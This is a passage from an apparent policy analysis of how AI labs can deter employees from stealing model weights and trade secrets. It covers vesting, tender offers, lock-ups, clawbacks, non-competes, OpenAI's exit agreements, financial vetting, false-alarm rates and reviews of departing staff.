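Dimmock and colleagues found a stronger effect among advisers whose careers would suffer less from misconduct. This fits the theory of forfeitable pay, because a need for money should matter more when people have less to lose by getting caught. It also suggests that unvested stock could offset some of the pressure on a lab employee with debts, if the stock has kept its value.

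In separate research, Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that only 7% of American financial advisers had any misconduct on their records. So most advisers who lost money on their homes probably didn't cheat anyone, and financial losses, like nationality, are a poor way to pick out suspects.

The advisers' losses are more like a fall in share prices than a lock-up. An adviser whose home loses value is poorer and often still owes as much on the mortgage, whereas an employee waiting to sell shares may be getting richer. A loss may also affect people more than a gain of the same size, so the result is compatible with the Swedish lottery study, in which winning money didn't make people more law-abiding.

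Advisers can also cheat customers in small amounts as part of their normal work, while someone who steals model weights has to copy the files and find a buyer. The closest equivalent at a lab may be smaller misconduct, such as betting on a release date or selling unpublished sales figures to an investor.

### Tender offers and lock-ups

In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of vested shares to outside investors in a tender offer, the largest cash-out of employee shares at any private company up to then. More than 600 people took part, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (Smalera, 2026). OpenAI had raised the limit from $10 million before the sale.

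At $30 million each, those 75 people received about $2.25 billion, a third of the total. The others averaged roughly $8 million. Some of the sellers had already left OpenAI, so most of its roughly 4,000 employees sold nothing. CNBC reported that the company had authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion, so some people who could have sold more probably chose not to.

Anthropic's employees also seem to have been in no hurry to sell. The company held a tender offer in April 2026 at a reported valuation of $350 billion. Smalera reports that the offer attracted fewer sellers than it could have taken because employees preferred to keep their stock. Those who waited gained, since the company's 13.4 billion shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the listing price. People desperate for cash would have been more likely to sell in April, although some employees may have had little vested stock to offer.

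Smalera argues that companies now use tender offers to retain staff, because an employee who expects another sale next year has a reason to stay for it. His employer, Augment, has an interest in the subject because its affiliate brokers shares in private companies. He also presents the opposing view that tender offers just let long-serving employees collect their return sooner.

In a tender offer, the company decides who may sell and how much. This gives a private lab some power even over vested stock, since it could exclude an employee it suspected of theft. The employee would still own the shares but might not be able to sell them until the company went public, which could take years.

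A stock market listing removes most of that power once the lock-up ends. Anthropic is releasing its shares in stages, and MarketWatch gives the following schedule from the final prospectus.

| Date | Shares that holders may start to sell |
| --- | --- |
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
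| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Two trading days after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

The first row covers current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. These people could sell up to a tenth of their stock that day. According to Fore, non-founder employees can sell another 35% after the 2026 results, so the four releases in between appear to be mainly for other shareholders. The remaining shares become available in stages over the following year.

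At a newly listed lab with these terms and a steady share price, the employee with $5 million of stock could sell $500,000 on the first day and another $1.75 million after the annual results. The sales would cover the $1.7 million tax bill only if the results came out before it was due. Many colleagues would be free to sell at the same time, which could push the price down. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports a warning from Jack Selby, who runs the venture firm Copper Sky, that the end of insiders' lock-ups could contribute to a wider fall in the market.

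Anthropic had earlier considered a longer lock-up than usual for shareholders, while letting some of them sell in the listing itself, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. xAI employees gained access to the stock market through SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026 and listed in June. OpenAI has not yet listed, so its staff still depend on tender offers to sell shares.

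### Who leaves when the stock no longer holds them

Studies of vesting and stock market listings show that people are more likely to leave once they no longer have to stay to keep their stock. The studies don't measure theft, but insiders often take files shortly before they leave.

*The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) studied FAS 123-R, an American accounting rule that made companies count stock options as an expense. Companies could avoid some of that expense by letting existing options vest before the rule took effect, and 723 did. Chief executives at those companies could then keep 33% more of their options if they left, and the share who left voluntarily rose from 5% to 21%.

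The date the rule took effect for each company depended on when its financial year ended, which has little to do with whether its chief executive wants to leave. The earlier vesting is therefore a likely cause of the extra departures. Jochem and colleagues conclude that deferred equity helps companies keep talented managers. Chief executives may be unusual, though, because they tend to hold more stock than other employees and can often retire on it.

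Ordinary employees also respond to vesting dates. *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) examined options granted to a wide range of staff and found that the quitting rate rose by 88% to 239% shortly after vesting. Only voluntary departures rose, and the effect was larger when the unexercised options were worth more. The options delayed departures by three to five months, which suggests that many of these employees had already decided to leave and were waiting for their options to vest.

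Monthly vesting leaves employees with no single date worth waiting for, so those who want to leave may go sooner. This ends their access sooner but also gives the lab less time to change their minds. A lock-up limits only when people can sell, so an employee with vested shares can resign during one, keep the stock and sell later, but may prefer to stay on the payroll until they have cash.

Stock market listings have a similar effect to vesting. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) compared companies that listed with companies that filed to list but withdrew. Companies with worse prospects might be more likely to withdraw, which could bias a simple comparison, so Bernstein used Nasdaq movements while companies were gathering orders for their shares. A falling market makes a company more likely to withdraw for reasons unrelated to its inventors.

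Inventors were about 18% more likely to leave companies that went public than companies that stayed private, according to a summary by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013). The quality of patents by inventors who stayed fell by 48%. The summary suggests that some inventors suddenly become millionaires and have less reason to stay, and that going public leaves inventors with a smaller share of the profits from their next invention.

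Tania Babina, Paige Ouimet and Rebecca Zarutskie found in US Census data that more employees left for start-ups after their company went public, but no more left for established companies. One likely reason is that money from stock makes it easier to accept the risks of a young company. This matters for theft because stolen files can be worth far more to someone with a large stake in a start-up, as in the earlier comparison of a founder with a salaried recruit.

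The effect on theft could be small or large. If 10% of a lab's 5,300 employees leave in a normal year and 1% of those who leave take valuable files, there would be about five thefts a year. An 18% rise in departures after a listing would bring that to about six, and a quadrupling, as happened among the chief executives, would bring it to about 21. The 1% could also change, because people who leave to start a competing company might have a use for the files, while those who retire would not.

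On the day Anthropic listed, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility of mass departures. It is too early to know whether they will happen, because employees have been able to sell only a small part of their stock. Early employees with large holdings of vested shares and options have the most freedom to leave, and some of them probably also know the most about how the company trains its models.

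### Money, loyalty and the freedom to object

Dario Amodei has expressed concern that new recruits are joining Anthropic for the money rather than its mission, according to an unnamed person cited by Axios. Fore reports that the company has increasingly tried to hire people motivated by the work. This is harder when applicants know what early employees' stock is worth.

People who join for money are not necessarily more likely to steal. They may leave sooner for a better offer, but they have a strong reason to protect their unvested stock. Someone committed to a mission may refuse any bribe and still give away secrets for a cause, as Kendall Myers did. Amodei's concern is easier to justify as a worry about retention, or about how staff will behave when safety conflicts with profit, than as a prediction of theft.

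Becoming rich doesn't always make people feel secure. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser who works with newly rich technology employees, told Axios that engineers with a lot of stock often ask, "What if that changes". The worry makes sense for someone who holds most of their wealth in one company's shares and expects AI to take over part of their work. It could make outside money more attractive, but it could also make the engineer more careful to keep a well-paid job.

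A cash-out makes it easier for an employee to leave, though any unvested stock is still a reason to stay. Someone with $20 million in cash from a tender offer has less to fear from dismissal and can afford to quit over a disagreement.

The same independence makes it easier to object openly to a lab's actions. In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose their vested stock if they didn't sign agreements not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused to sign even though he said the stock made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI then dropped the requirement and said it had never taken back anyone's vested stock. Few people would risk most of their family's money in this way, and refusing would have been much easier for someone who had already sold their shares.

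Cashing out probably encourages public criticism more than theft. An employee who objects publicly without disclosing secrets mainly risks the job and future stock, which matter less to someone with $20 million in the bank. A thief also risks prison and court-ordered damages. Selling shares doesn't reduce either risk, and the extra cash gives the former employer more to recover.

Employees can object without giving up their jobs if the lab gives them a safe way to do it. Anthropic planned to issue its employees, apart from the co-founders, a class of stock with votes on limited matters but no right to money. An employee who can't sell their other shares would still have that vote, although it may not cover the issue they care about. If raising a concern openly could cost someone several million dollars, they may stay silent or leak documents anonymously. A large block of unvested stock could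 therefore discourage theft for money while making some secret disclosures more likely.

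## What can labs do with pay, contracts and financial checks?

A lab can arrange pay so that honest employees always have something to lose and can raise cash when they need it. Pay deters theft only if the thief risks being caught, so these arrangements work better when the lab also raises the chance of detection by strictly limiting access to valuable files and logging what people copy.

### Steadier grants and regular sales

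A single large grant deters theft less as it vests, so a lab could make smaller grants every year instead. Suppose one researcher gets a $4 million grant that vests monthly over four years, and another gets a new $1 million grant every year, each vesting monthly over four years. At a constant share price, the first researcher's unvested stock falls from $4 million to zero. Once the second researcher has four overlapping grants, they also vest $1 million of stock a year, but their unvested stock stays between $1.5 million and $2.5 million. With a 10% chance of being caught, that stock raises the smallest bribe worth taking by at least $167,000.

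The drawback is that the second researcher earns only $250,000 of stock in the first year, so a competitor could easily make a better offer. A lab can solve this by giving a large first grant and adding smaller ones from the second year, but that costs more.

Yearly grants don't deter someone who has decided to resign. A lab could instead hold back some pay until after the employee leaves. For example, it could promise $500,000, paid one year after departure if a review of its logs finds no theft. For a departing employee who faces $3 million in other penalties and a 10% chance of being caught, this raises the payoff needed to make theft worthwhile from $333,000 to $389,000. If the review raised the chance of being caught to 50%, most of the benefit would come from the review, because that threshold would be $3 million without the deferred payment and $3.5 million with it.

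Regular chances to sell stock address a different motive, the shortage of cash. An employee with $5 million of vested stock who can sell a tenth of it every six months can raise $500,000 in the first sale, which is enough for a house deposit but not for retirement. Fixed sale dates also help, because employees can arrange a loan to last until the next one. However, employees with cash may leave sooner, as they tend to after a stock market listing.

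Raising contractors' pay is cheap by comparison. Giving 200 contractors with sensitive access a $20,000 raise would cost $4 million a year, less than the average stock pay of three OpenAI employees. But a contractor who expects to stay three years would have only $60,000 more to lose, which adds less than $7,000 to the threshold at a 10% chance of being caught. The raise might reduce resentment and turnover, as higher wages seem to do in shops, but it wouldn't stop a well-funded buyer.

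Companies also have a legal reason to treat contractors differently from staff. In 2000, Microsoft agreed to pay $97 million to settle claims by long-term temporary workers, some of whom it had excluded from its employee stock plan. For the few roles with the most sensitive access, a lab could avoid this problem by hiring contractors as employees and giving them stock.

### Taking pay back after a theft

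A clawback on vested stock could deter rich employees who have little unvested stock left. Suppose an employee has $10 million of vested stock and a 10% chance of being caught. If the lab can take the stock back on its own finding of theft, the gain needed to make theft worthwhile rises by $1.1 million. If the lab must first prove the theft in court and succeeds half the time, it rises by about $556,000.

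The stricter standard of proof halves the deterrent, but it protects innocent employees from a company that wants its stock back. It also helps the stock remain a deterrent, because employees have less reason to stay honest if they might lose their stock anyway. If they think there is a 20% chance of losing $5 million of vested stock despite behaving well, they can expect to keep only $4 million on average by staying honest.

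A clawback may add little if the lab can already sue a thief for more than the stock is worth. Its main advantage is that the lab doesn't have to prove how much a stolen training method was worth. There is little direct evidence on whether clawbacks prevent theft. Since 2015, British regulators have required banks to be able to recover senior staff's bonuses for at least seven years, but that rule targets reckless risk-taking and misconduct in finance.

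Delaware, where many large American companies are legally registered, allows harsh contract terms. Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Restrictive Covenants That Forfeit an Employee's Equity* describes a company that dismissed an executive after discovering he had formed a competing business. The company cancelled his vested and unvested equity units, then tried to enforce the restrictions in the same agreement. A lower court ruled that the restrictions had lapsed because he no longer had the units he had received in exchange for accepting them.

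The state's Supreme Court reversed that decision in February 2026. *Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Automatic Forfeiture Provision Does Not Invalidate Contract* (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2026) explains that whether a contract is binding depends on what each side received when they signed it. Under this reasoning, a lab could cancel a thief's stock without releasing the thief from other promises in the same agreement, such as a duty of confidentiality. The court sent the case back for further proceedings without deciding whether those particular restrictions were valid.

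California, where most of the leading American labs are based, gives employees more protection. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 692* (2025) bans most contract terms that make workers owe their employer money when they leave. It covers contracts signed on or after 1 January 2026.

The act still allows clawbacks of signing bonuses under strict conditions. The employee must be able to consult a lawyer and must have the option of receiving the money later, with no duty to repay it. The amount owed must shrink over time and reach zero within two years. The employer can claim it only if the employee quit or was dismissed for misconduct. On a $2 million bonus with a two-year term, someone dismissed for misconduct after nine months would owe $1.25 million. Cooley's *Action Required for Many Employers as New California Law Restricts Sign-On Bonuses* (2025) warns that many existing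 contracts don't meet these conditions.

The law on stock is less certain. Mondaq's *California's Assembly Bill 692 Restricting Many So-Called Stay-or-Pay Employment Contract Terms* notes that the act doesn't explicitly address agreements tied to stock, such as loans for exercising options. A clawback triggered by proven theft is probably safer than one triggered by leaving the company. Ordinary vesting looks secure, because the California Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that an employer could keep an employee's unvested restricted stock when he resigned.

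### Penalties for joining a competitor

Some contracts take stock away from people who join a competitor, whether or not they stole anything. Delaware courts generally enforce these terms. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (January 2024), the state's Supreme Court let a financial partnership withhold money from former partners who later competed with it. Mayer Brown's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Forfeiture-for-Competition Provision in Limited Partnership Agreement* (2024) explains that the court did not treat the term as a non-compete, so it did not have to decide whether the restriction was reasonable.

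The same court extended this rule to RSUs in December 2024. Robert Rutledge, a plant manager at the car parts company LKQ, had a salary of $109,000 when he resigned and joined a competitor. LKQ demanded the hundreds of thousands of dollars in proceeds from stock it had given him over eight years. Chief Justice Seitz (2024), in *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge*, reasoned that such a term leaves people free to work wherever they like if they accept the financial cost. He left open whether courts should review a clawback so extreme that an unsophisticated employee has no real choice. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that had asked for the ruling, then applied it to Rutledge's agreements.

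Other states disagree. The American law firm Ogletree notes that Illinois courts must consider whether such a term is reasonable. California goes further and voids nearly all non-competes. In 1965, its Supreme Court applied the same rule to a company that had stopped a retired employee's pension because he joined a competitor.

A federal appeals court later allowed an employer to take back stock option gains. Cooley's *Non-Competes-Stock Option Forfeitures* describes this as a sharp break from earlier state rulings. Decisions like the federal one relied on an exception for narrow restraints, which the California Supreme Court rejected in 2008, according to Simpson Thacher's *California Supreme Court Rejects Ninth Circuit’s “Narrow Restraint” Exception* (2008).

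A lab can't easily avoid California's rules on non-competes by choosing another state's law. California's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5* makes non-competes that are void under California law unenforceable wherever the employee signed them. Troutman (2019), a law firm, reports that Delaware courts have applied California law to people who live and work in California, even when the contract specified Delaware law. A star recruit whose own lawyer negotiated the choice of state law might be an exception.

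Penalties for joining a competitor are a poor defence against theft. If everyone who moves to a competitor loses $5 million, a thief who moves loses no more than an honest colleague. The penalty may persuade both to stay at the lab, but it gives someone who leaves no reason not to take files. A new employer can also cancel out the penalty with a make-whole award. If employees instead lost the $5 million for theft, only the thief would have to give it up.

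In Britain, employers can enforce reasonable non-competes and keep departing staff on paid notice without giving them any work. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-competes of up to a year for some British AI staff, and that some of them were still paid during that time. Google said it used such terms selectively. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that staff contacted him every week in despair about how to escape these terms.

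A paid notice period can make a rival's offer less attractive, and what a researcher remembers loses value during the wait. Someone on notice is also still an employee and may have pay to lose. But anyone who plans to steal can copy the files before resigning. Six months of pay, at OpenAI's average stock compensation and a salary of $200,000 a year, would cost $850,000 per person, and a long wait could make employees resent the lab.

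### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024, OpenAI threatened to cancel the vested stock of departing staff who wouldn't promise not to criticise it, which shows how much damage such terms can do. The news site Vox reported on 17 May that the promise lasted for life and that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it (quoted in Willison, 2024).

In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Sam Altman responded that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He admitted that the exit documents had contained a term about cancelling equity, but said he hadn't known about it.

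Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over employees' equity. It also reported that some departing employees had only seven days to decide whether to sign the exit papers, and that the company could exclude former employees from tender offers. The documents made Altman's explanation harder to believe, although his signature doesn't prove that he had read the terms.

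On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also released most of them from promises not to criticise it.

The threat attached a financial penalty to criticism, including criticism about safety. It did nothing to protect trade secrets, because OpenAI's staff already owed the company a duty of confidentiality. It may also have made some employees angrier with the company. The factory study of pay cuts suggested that people who feel badly treated may steal more even when they have just as much to lose.

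In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from reporting concerns to the authorities. US law protects someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. But a lab can do something dangerous without breaking any law, and an employee who reports it may not have this protection.

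A lab that wants a clawback for theft should define theft narrowly, as copying or passing on confidential material for personal gain or for a competitor or foreign government. The contract could exempt safety reports to regulators and let a neutral arbitrator decide disputed cases. These limits would weaken deterrence somewhat, since an arbitrator might side with a thief, but employees would have less reason to fear that the lab would use the clause against critics.

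### How the US government checks people's finances

The US government examines people's finances before giving them access to classified information. Guideline F of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *SEAD 4* sets the financial criteria. Debt is a concern partly because someone deep in debt might break the law to get out of it, and partly because failing to pay debts may indicate poor self-control. Officials weigh each warning sign against any mitigating circumstances.

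| Warning sign in Guideline F | What may excuse it | Difficulty at an AI lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debts the person can't pay | Job loss, illness or divorce, if the person acted responsibly | Someone rich in stock may be short of cash until the next sale |
| Failure to pay tax | An arrangement with the tax authority | Exercising options can bring a very large tax bill |
| Hidden gambling losses | Counselling, and signs that the problem is under control | The employer may never learn of them |
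| Unexplained affluence | A legal source of income | Many colleagues have suddenly become rich |

The checks continue after someone gets a clearance. Under *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2017), from the same office, people with top secret clearances must report bankruptcy, debts more than 120 days overdue and unusual windfalls of $10,000 or more. ClearanceJobs' *Why You Should Always Self Report an Inheritance* (2020) adds that they must report colleagues' unexplained affluence, though many would rather not get involved. The government has largely replaced investigations every five or ten years with continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records.

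Applicants can be refused a security clearance without having done anything illegal. The Department of Defense (2017) refused one to a man who had helped sell $500,000 of gold in the Cayman Islands and later mailed assets worth $190,000 to a depository, reportedly as a favour to a wealthy friend. Officials were not satisfied that giving him access was clearly consistent with the national interest. A lab that rejected people on similar grounds would lose many good researchers.

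Even this level of scrutiny can fail. Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow, and he explained his spending by saying his wife's family was rich.

### What private labs can check

Gekker and colleagues want the government to help labs adapt these checks for their most sensitive staff. They note that commercial background checks usually cover only criminal records and past jobs. They suggest repeating checks periodically and whenever someone gains significantly more access. They also suggest using parts of the clearance process without granting a formal clearance. But they warn that very restrictive vetting could slow research and make a lab less attractive to talented people.

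American law allows private employers to run credit checks with the person's written permission. An employer that plans to reject someone because of the report must first give them a copy. California bars credit checks for most jobs but makes an exception for people with access to trade secrets, which would cover many lab researchers. Employers generally can't dismiss someone solely for having gone bankrupt, and federal law bars most of them from using polygraphs to screen applicants. European data protection law requires employers to show that collecting personal information is necessary and proportionate.

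A credit report lists loans and missed payments, but not salary, savings or shares. It can show that someone is struggling with debt, but not that a foreign government has paid them. To look for unexplained affluence, a lab would need bank and investment records, which few employees would hand over willingly. Asking for them could also do more harm than good if staff began to feel like suspects.

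Sudden wealth is a much weaker warning sign of theft at a lab than in a government office. Suppose that one person in 5,000 is a thief and that 60% of thieves make a conspicuous purchase, such as a house bought for cash. If only 1% of honest people in a government office make such a purchase, someone who makes one has about a 1 in 84 chance of being a thief. If 40% of honest people at a newly listed lab make one, the chance is about 1 in 3,300, compared with 1 in 5,000 before the purchase.

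The lab knows how much stock each employee has been able to sell. An employee who spends $3 million in cash while nearly all their shares are still under a lock-up stands out more than one who spends it after the lock-up ends. But the money might have come from a spouse, an inheritance or shares in a former employer, so the spending would justify asking the employee about it, but not accusing them.

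### One thief among 5,000

Any screening test has a false alarm rate, which is the share of innocent people it flags. If a lab has 5,000 staff and one is a thief, a test with a 5% false alarm rate flags about 250 innocent people. Even if the test also flags the thief, each flagged person has only about a 1 in 251 chance of being the thief.

| Who the lab tests | False alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is the thief |
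| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 5,000 staff | 5% | 250 | 0.4% |
| All 5,000 staff | 1% | 50 | 2% |
| 200 people with access to weights, including the thief | 5% | 10 | 9% |

At 20 hours per investigation, clearing 250 people would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one investigator's time. Testing fewer people would greatly reduce this work, but it only helps if the thief is among those tested. This is one reason to give fewer people access.

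A real test would also miss some thieves. In Herbig's data, sources reported debt trouble for about a third of the American spies. Suppose one employee in 5,000 is a thief, and a debt check flags a third of thieves and 5% of everyone else. Only about one flagged person in 750 would be a thief. The rest would include people with medical bills, a divorce or a tax bill on shares they can't sell.

Continuous checks can produce even more false alarms. If a test flags 5% of innocent staff each month, independently of earlier results, it will flag about 46% of them at least once within a year. In practice, the figure would be lower because the same people's debts would often show up month after month.

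*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that labs confidentially tell regulators how many people they have flagged, and counts a low number as one piece of evidence that the risk is under control. A low number could be misleading on its own. Reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would cut the number of people flagged from 251 to 51, but the lab would still have one thief.

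### Helping employees under pressure

False alarms do much less harm if the lab responds to an employee's debt by offering help. If 250 employees are in financial trouble, offering them advice makes sense even if none of them would steal. A lab could pay for independent tax and debt advisers who keep these conversations confidential. Advice before an employee exercises options could prevent some of the worst tax bills.

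Hardship loans can help employees whose wealth is tied up in stock. If a lab lent $100,000 each to 50 employees and a tenth of the money was never repaid, it would lose $500,000, a third of the average OpenAI employee's stock pay for 2025. But California's Assembly Bill No. 692 generally bars employers from making a loan fall due when the employee leaves, except in contracts to buy, finance or rent a home. A California lab should therefore expect former employees to repay on the original schedule. Federal law also bars listed companies from making personal loans to their directors and top executives.

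Loans won't help an employee threatened by a blackmailer or foreign government. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* asks whether labs have confidential channels for employees who think someone is targeting them. If the first person to report an approach through such a channel loses access to their project, the next may keep quiet. The US clearance rules count prompt reporting of foreign contacts and threats in a person's favour, and a lab could do the same.

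Employees who report bribe offers can help their employers stop attacks. In 2020, a Russian man, Egor Kriuchkov, offered an employee at Tesla's Nevada factory $1 million to put malicious software on the company's network. The employee told Tesla, which contacted the FBI, and Kriuchkov later pleaded guilty. Tesla would have had much less chance of stopping the attack if the employee had refused the money and told nobody. This one case doesn't show whether pay, loyalty or fear of being caught mattered most to him.

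Some employees will already be open to blackmail because they have done something wrong, such as giving a recruiter a harmless-looking document for a small fee. David Charney, a psychiatrist who interviewed imprisoned spies, has proposed a government office where spies could turn themselves in and avoid prison. A lab can't promise immunity from prosecution, but it could promise to take an early confession into account. However, some people may be more willing to take a first step toward spying if they think they can confess later.

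### When someone resigns

Thefts often happen close to a resignation, so a lab can learn more by reviewing what departing employees downloaded than by checking everyone's debts. Suppose 500 people leave in a year and five of them take valuable files. If the review catches all five but also flags 5% of the others, it would flag about 30 people, about one in six of whom would be a thief.

The review needs to cover the weeks before the resignation as well as the notice period, because people often copy files before they give notice. The lab can also end someone's access to sensitive systems on the day they resign and keep paying them. This costs less than a year-long non-compete and doesn't stop an honest person from taking another job.

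Applying the same review to every departing employee would make it harder for managers to single out critics or people from a particular country. Staff would also know in advance that the lab will check. But a review of downloads can't detect photos of a screen taken with a personal phone.
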